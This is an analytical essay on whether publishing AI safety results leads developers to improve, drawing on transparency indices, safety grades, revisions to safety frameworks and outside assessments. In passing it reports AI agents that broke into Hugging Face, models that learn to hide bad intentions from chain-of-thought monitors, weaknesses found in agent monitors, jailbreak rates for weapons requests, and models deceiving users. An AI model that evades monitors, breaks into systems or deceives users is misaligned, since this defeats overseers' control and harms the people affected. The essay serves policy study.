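Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year publishes a bad safety result. Twenty per cent of its customers see the result, half of those understand it, and 5 per cent of those who understand it leave. If those who leave spend as much as other customers, the developer loses 0.5 per cent of its revenue, or $100 million a year. At a profit margin of 40 per cent, its profit falls by $40 million a year.

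If nothing else is at stake, the developer would spend at most $40 million to avoid the loss. That limit would be the same whether the fault threatened $10 million or $10 billion of damage to other people, unless more customers would leave because of the larger threat.

Better disclosure could greatly increase the developer's loss. If every customer saw and understood the result and 5 per cent left, the developer would lose $1 billion in sales and $400 million in profit. It would lose more if those customers stayed away for several years. But the pressure would still depend on how much customers minded the fault, which may have little to do with how much harm it could do.

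Customers have less reason to reward safety when the harm falls on third parties, who are neither the seller nor the buyer. In health care, the patient who chooses a hospital is also the person a bad operation would hurt. Similarly, if an AI agent cheats, the work of the company that bought it suffers. But the harm from biological weapons would fall largely on other people. Gray Swan reports that attempts to get help with such weapons broke through the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9 per cent of the time and those of Gemini 4 Neon 6.2 per cent. A firm that wants a model to answer its customers' emails gains almost nothing from the lower rate. If stricter safeguards also block some legitimate requests, a biology company might even prefer the weaker ones.

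Some buyers care about strangers, perhaps including the people who left ChatGPT over a military contract. The selection pathway works only if there are enough of these buyers and they keep caring when the safer product costs more or does less.

### When moving customers lowers the risk

In a hypothetical market, two developers have equal shares. One causes harm in 1 per cent of uses and the other in 4 per cent, so the average is 2.5 per cent. If publishing these rates raises the safer developer's share to 70 per cent, the average falls to 1.9 per cent, a drop of almost a quarter, even though neither developer's own rate has improved.

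Suppose instead that 1 and 4 per cent are the developers' yearly chances of causing a catastrophe, whatever their market shares. If the two chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.99 × 0.96), or about 5 per cent, both before and after the customers move. To lower it, the riskier developer would have to become safer or stop building such models. If it cut its risk to 2 per cent, the combined chance would fall to about 3 per cent.

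The effect of customers moving to safer developers depends on the danger. Cheating and bad advice grow with use, so the move reduces them directly. A dangerous model could be stolen, or escape during testing, even if its developer had few customers. Losing revenue might force that developer to train smaller models, but it might also tempt it to spend less on safety to catch up.

### Models that nobody outside can buy

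Some of the dangers that don't depend on market share come from models that developers use themselves. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that do AI research, generate training data or maintain the developer's own systems. If such a model had bad goals, or an attacker had compromised it, it could put exploitable flaws into code or poison the training data of its successors. Some of these models are also on sale, but others have no customers, so a worried customer can't stop buying them. They speed up the developer's research whether or not anyone buys its products.

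Customers could boycott the developer's other products, as they did over the Pentagon deal, but they would first have to learn about the problem. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU's code calls for a description of how a model contributes to AI development. Charnock and colleagues write that neither specifies what the public should learn about internal use, and that developers have no standard way of reporting it.

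Developers publish some information voluntarily, such as the section on internal deployment in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). But a system card published at release comes too late to affect earlier use inside the company. Anthropic's staff, for example, used its Mythos model widely in the later stages of its development. Charnock and colleagues propose reporting scores on selected tests after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They would send the more sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders, who may be able to demand changes but are not choosing a product.

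### Large buyers, insurers, investors and staff

The customers in these examples have so far been numerous, small and poorly informed. Selection looks more promising if we count as customers everyone who can withhold something a developer needs, much as the health care version includes doctors and health plans as well as patients.

If a customer that provided 5 per cent of the invented developer's revenue left, the developer could lose $1 billion in sales. A buyer of that size could pay experts to read the system cards, run its own tests and ask to see confidential results before signing. A large bank would also have legal and commercial reasons to worry about harm to its account holders, who are third parties to its contract with the developer, but less reason to worry about a pandemic.

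Insurers could make developers pay for some of the remaining harm. An insurer that covers a developer's liability has to pay when injured third parties win damages, so it has reason to charge a risky developer more or refuse cover. This depends on courts holding developers liable. It also works poorly for the largest disasters, because insurers normally cap what they pay, and damage above the cap does not affect the premium.

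Investors look years ahead, so a small loss of customers that seems likely to continue could lower a developer's value by much more than $40 million. Axios describes business adoption as a key measure for investors as Anthropic and OpenAI move towards going public. But investors who watch adoption will add to the pressure on developers to do whatever wins customers, including lowering prices and loosening safeguards.

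Only a developer's staff can act on unpublished information about its internal models. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, and a developer that ignored its own test results might lose some of them to a rival. But the unreleased model would still be running, and the staff who stayed to oversee it might be the least worried.

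## Change and reputation: do AI developers improve when they are measured?

If customers do little to make developers prevent harm to third parties, developers need another reason to improve. Hospitals often had one because they learned something new about themselves from a report. An AI developer usually writes its own report, such as a system card, from its own tests, so its staff learn nothing new about their model from publishing it.

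Publication can still help in other ways. Through the change pathway, developers can learn how they compare with rivals and what faults outsiders have found that they missed. The public can also put pressure on a company that does badly, which is part of the reputation pathway.

### An index of openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few comparisons of AI companies that go back several years. Its first edition (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a developer discloses the size of its model. The best score was 54, but 82 of the questions were satisfied by at least one developer, so the researchers advised companies to copy their competitors' practices.

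*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains how the index is supposed to change companies. It draws attention to what companies disclose, which makes it easier for journalists, policymakers, investors and customers to press for more. It also gives companies concrete targets and helps employees who want more openness. The targets and the employees could change companies even without outside pressure.

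| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Questions | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public documents | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies filed reports | Same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies filed reports, researchers compiled six | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 41 | 95 |

The average score rose by 21 points in 2024, when companies began to file their own reports. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one. Each company released previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 questions. This is the clearest effect of the index, because companies disclosed the information when asked for it. Some of it was easy to disclose, however. Several companies, for example, explained that they used no human labour to create training data.

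The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers replaced most of the questions and made several of the others stricter. They also added companies that disclose little, and half as many companies filed their own reports. Those that did not file scored about half as high as those that did. Seven of the nine companies that appeared in both editions scored lower in 2025, but a harder test could have lowered their scores even if they disclosed as much as before.

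Companies that stopped disclosing information provide better evidence of a decline, because they had already shown that they could disclose it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives several examples. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported the size of its training data, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. Neither did so in 2025. Meta had published the kinds of behaviour it prohibited in its Llama 2 model, but published neither such a list nor a technical report for Llama 4. The index links this retreat to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market.

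Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the 2025 table. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a very high one. Similarly, New York's poorly performing hospitals used the state's data, while the mediocre ones mostly did not. But fear of a low ranking did not motivate every company. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

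The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. The researchers suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks. If so, the high scores come more from selection than from reputation. However, none of the three is a frontier developer, and Amazon, which the researchers put in the same group, scored only 39.

The index measures how much developers disclose, not how safe their models are. A developer that publishes its risk tests gets the point whether the results are good or terrible, so the developer of a dangerous model could outscore the developer of a safe one by documenting more. Higher scores would therefore mean that companies disclose more, but not necessarily that their models do less harm. The December 2025 edition still appeared to be the latest in early December 2026.

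### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring safety. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, designed the index to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and a survey of the companies. The table compares the companies' scores with those in the *AI Safety Index* (2025), on a scale where 4.0 is an A. Existential safety covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity.

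| Company | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Existential safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | F |
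| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

Six of the seven companies graded in both years improved, mostly by small amounts. But between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, four companies' grades fell and only one rose. The set of indicators also changed over the year. The scores are therefore weak evidence of any trend, and they do not show what the companies would have done without the index. The July 2026 edition was still the latest in early December.

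The panel's findings about promises to pause are more troubling. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. These four companies had the best grades and all answered the institute's survey, yet they backed away from some of their most demanding commitments while the index was running.

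Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, says in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". More than half of the companies now answer it, when at first there was almost no interest. That may be true, but the institute has an obvious stake in saying so, and answering a survey does not make a model safer. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, and they include all three companies with failing grades. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the hospitals with poor published scores worked hardest to improve.

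Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with the weights can run and modify the model, so Mistral's business customers can build in the controls they need. The objection has some force for ordinary business use but less for deliberate misuse, because a criminal who downloads the weights will not add controls. It also doesn't explain why Mistral has not published a safety framework, though the institute's panel asked it to.

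Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. A company with a bad grade can dismiss it as the opinion of its critics. The Wisconsin managers with the worst scores also distrusted the data but acted on it.

### Commitments that change quietly

Public pressure can only work on what the public notices. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) examined whether readers can tell when developers change their safety frameworks. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers, looking for changes that mattered, such as a different danger threshold or a "must" that became a "may". Zhu then checked whether a reader could have learned of each change from the developer's own account of the revision.

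Developers published accounts of eight of the revisions, which contained 392 such changes. The accounts did not properly identify 252 of these changes, or 64 per cent. They mentioned the general kind of commitment that had changed for 134 of them, but gave no hint of the other 118, or 30 per cent of the 392. xAI made the remaining four revisions and published no account of any of them.

Seventy-five per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The share falls to just under half if we also count the 173 new commitments, so the frameworks did not simply shrink. But developers were less open about weakening commitments than strengthening them. In their accounts of the changes, they failed to identify 70 per cent of the weakened commitments and 52 per cent of the strengthened ones.

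One Google DeepMind threshold, for AI that substantially speeds up research, used to include a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new version mentions only "historical rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Zhu does not accuse the companies of hiding anything, since the people who write the announcements may simply be most enthusiastic about the new measures. The counts are also open to doubt because AI models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. The models' codes often differed on whether an account had fully announced a change or only mentioned it, but the overall pattern held when different models did the coding.

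Whatever the motive, companies get credit for what they add to a framework and less blame for what they remove. Anyone who grades only the current version will also miss how much stronger the previous one was. Publishing a marked-up copy that shows every edit would solve much of this problem. Anthropic published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. California's law requires developers to justify a material change, but not to list what changed.

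### Face recognition and other test cases

The best example of AI developers improving after bad publicity comes from face recognition. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, and found that they worked much better for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' systems, along with systems from Amazon and Kairos. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the original three had narrowed their gaps considerably. Amazon and Kairos had gaps about as large as the original three had had a year earlier.

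The comparison makes it unlikely that the whole industry was improving at the same pace anyway. Amazon and Kairos could also have read the first study and tested their own systems, so general knowledge of the problem does not seem to have been enough to prompt improvement. But the named companies received bad publicity and specific findings about their own products at the same time, and no company received the findings in private, so it is unclear whether the information or the embarrassment led them to improve. They may also have feared losing customers, since a system that misreads many faces is a worse product. The case covers only five companies, not chosen at random, but it is good evidence that a public audit can work.

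Evidence about frontier developers is thinner. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the promises they made to President Biden's administration. The average score was 53 per cent. However, without a record of what the companies did before they made the promises, nobody can tell whether the promises changed anything.

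Eleven of the 16 companies had published nothing about how they protect their models' weights from theft. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that 8 of 13 companies now disclose their protections, and attributes some of the new disclosures to the index. But only two of the eleven, IBM and Meta, are among the 13, so most of the apparent progress comes from looking at different companies. Publishing a security measure also doesn't show that a company has improved it.

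A recent case is less encouraging. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can monitor this "chain of thought" for signs of bad behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and disclosed that its reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes the scrutiny that followed, including questions from a US senator, and concludes that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. System cards normally appear at release, so the criticism probably came too late to affect the decision to release the model, but OpenAI could have expected it and still went ahead.

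### Can developers fix what they find?

A developer that wants to improve also has to know how. Lack of capacity was the second barrier in Berwick, James and Coye's paper, and AI developers probably face it more with some faults than with others. Sometimes they already have the means to act. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face if it had been running.

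Faults in a model's behaviour can be harder to remove. Davies and Bearman warn that if a developer trains a model by penalising bad intentions in its written reasoning, the model may learn to hide them instead of behaving better. A developer could also fix a fault in the situations it tests but leave it in others.

In an invented example, a model deceives its users 10 per cent of the time, and a public test covers a fifth of the situations in which it does so. After new training, the rate falls to 1 per cent in the tested situations and 9 per cent in the rest. The published rate has fallen by 90 per cent, but the overall rate has fallen by only about a quarter, to 7.4 per cent. The effect is much the same as if the developer had gamed the test, although nobody tried to cheat.

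Comparison with rivals is also less useful when no rival has solved the problem. A hospital with too many haemorrhages could copy the routines of a better one, and a secretive developer can copy a more open developer's documents. But none of the nine companies in the July index scored above a D+ for existential safety, so a developer that wanted to do much better would have nobody to imitate.

### Outside assessors

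The hospitals learned something new about themselves, and AI developers can do the same with the help of outside assessors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes two trials in which assessors worked inside a company with access to its systems and staff. In March 2026 an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. This is a clear example of the change pathway, and it did not require publication.

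In the summer, the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that broke into Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such assessors, in Anthropic's case on a continuing basis. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

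The paper recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive details but not findings that merely made it look bad. It would also have to publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and later report on its progress. Researchers could then see whether a finding led to a change, which they can rarely do now.

### Indicators that reassure rivals

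Some developers may want to be safer but fear that their rivals will not follow. Davies and Bearman think this is true of readable chains of thought, which most frontier developers seem to value, but each may hesitate to accept the drawbacks of keeping them if competitors don't. They propose five standard indicators, which cover outside access to the reasoning, how readable it is, how faithful it is, how often monitors miss harmful behaviour, and how much seeing the reasoning helps monitors. None of the three leading developers reports all five, but at least one developer has reported each indicator.

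A simple game shows when such disclosure could help. Two developers each decide whether to keep their models' reasoning readable. If both do, each gains 3. If only one does, that developer loses 2 and its rival gains 2. If neither does, both get 0. A developer that thinks its rival will keep reasoning readable with probability *p* expects 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) from keeping its own readable and 2*p* from not doing so. Keeping it readable is better when *p* is more than two-thirds, so an indicator that raises *p* from one-half to nine-tenths would change the developer's decision.

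The answer depends on how much a developer gains by giving up readable reasoning while its rival keeps it. If that were worth 4 instead of 2, giving it up would be better whatever the rival did, and reassurance would not help. Developers that made their pause pledges depend on competitors imply that they are in the situation where reassurance can help. Reliable indicators would be one way to find out whether they are.

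### Regulators who act on disclosure

In the last route, a government can read a disclosure and order a change, without relying on customers or willing companies. The US government has already intervened informally. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government asked Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of their hacking abilities. It then asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while the model's capabilities were assessed. OpenAI released the model to the public in July.

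Three proposals in Congress would formalize this power. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release of an advanced model. None had become law by early December.

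Public scorecards can also contribute to this route. The first transparency index influenced the disclosure rules in the EU's AI Act, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and one of its leaders, Rishi Bommasani, helped write the EU's Code of Practice. The code may have affected which risks companies look for. Google DeepMind's framework now covers harmful manipulation, which the code lists as a systemic risk. An index might therefore change what the law requires of a company even if it doesn't embarrass the company.

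Regulation still depends on honest measurement. England's ambulance services improved when managers could lose their jobs over poor ratings, but some also altered their recorded response times. A developer that expects a bad test result to block a release has a similar reason to test less thoroughly or describe the result favourably. A regulator with the power to block models would need its own staff, or independent assessors, to run some of the tests.
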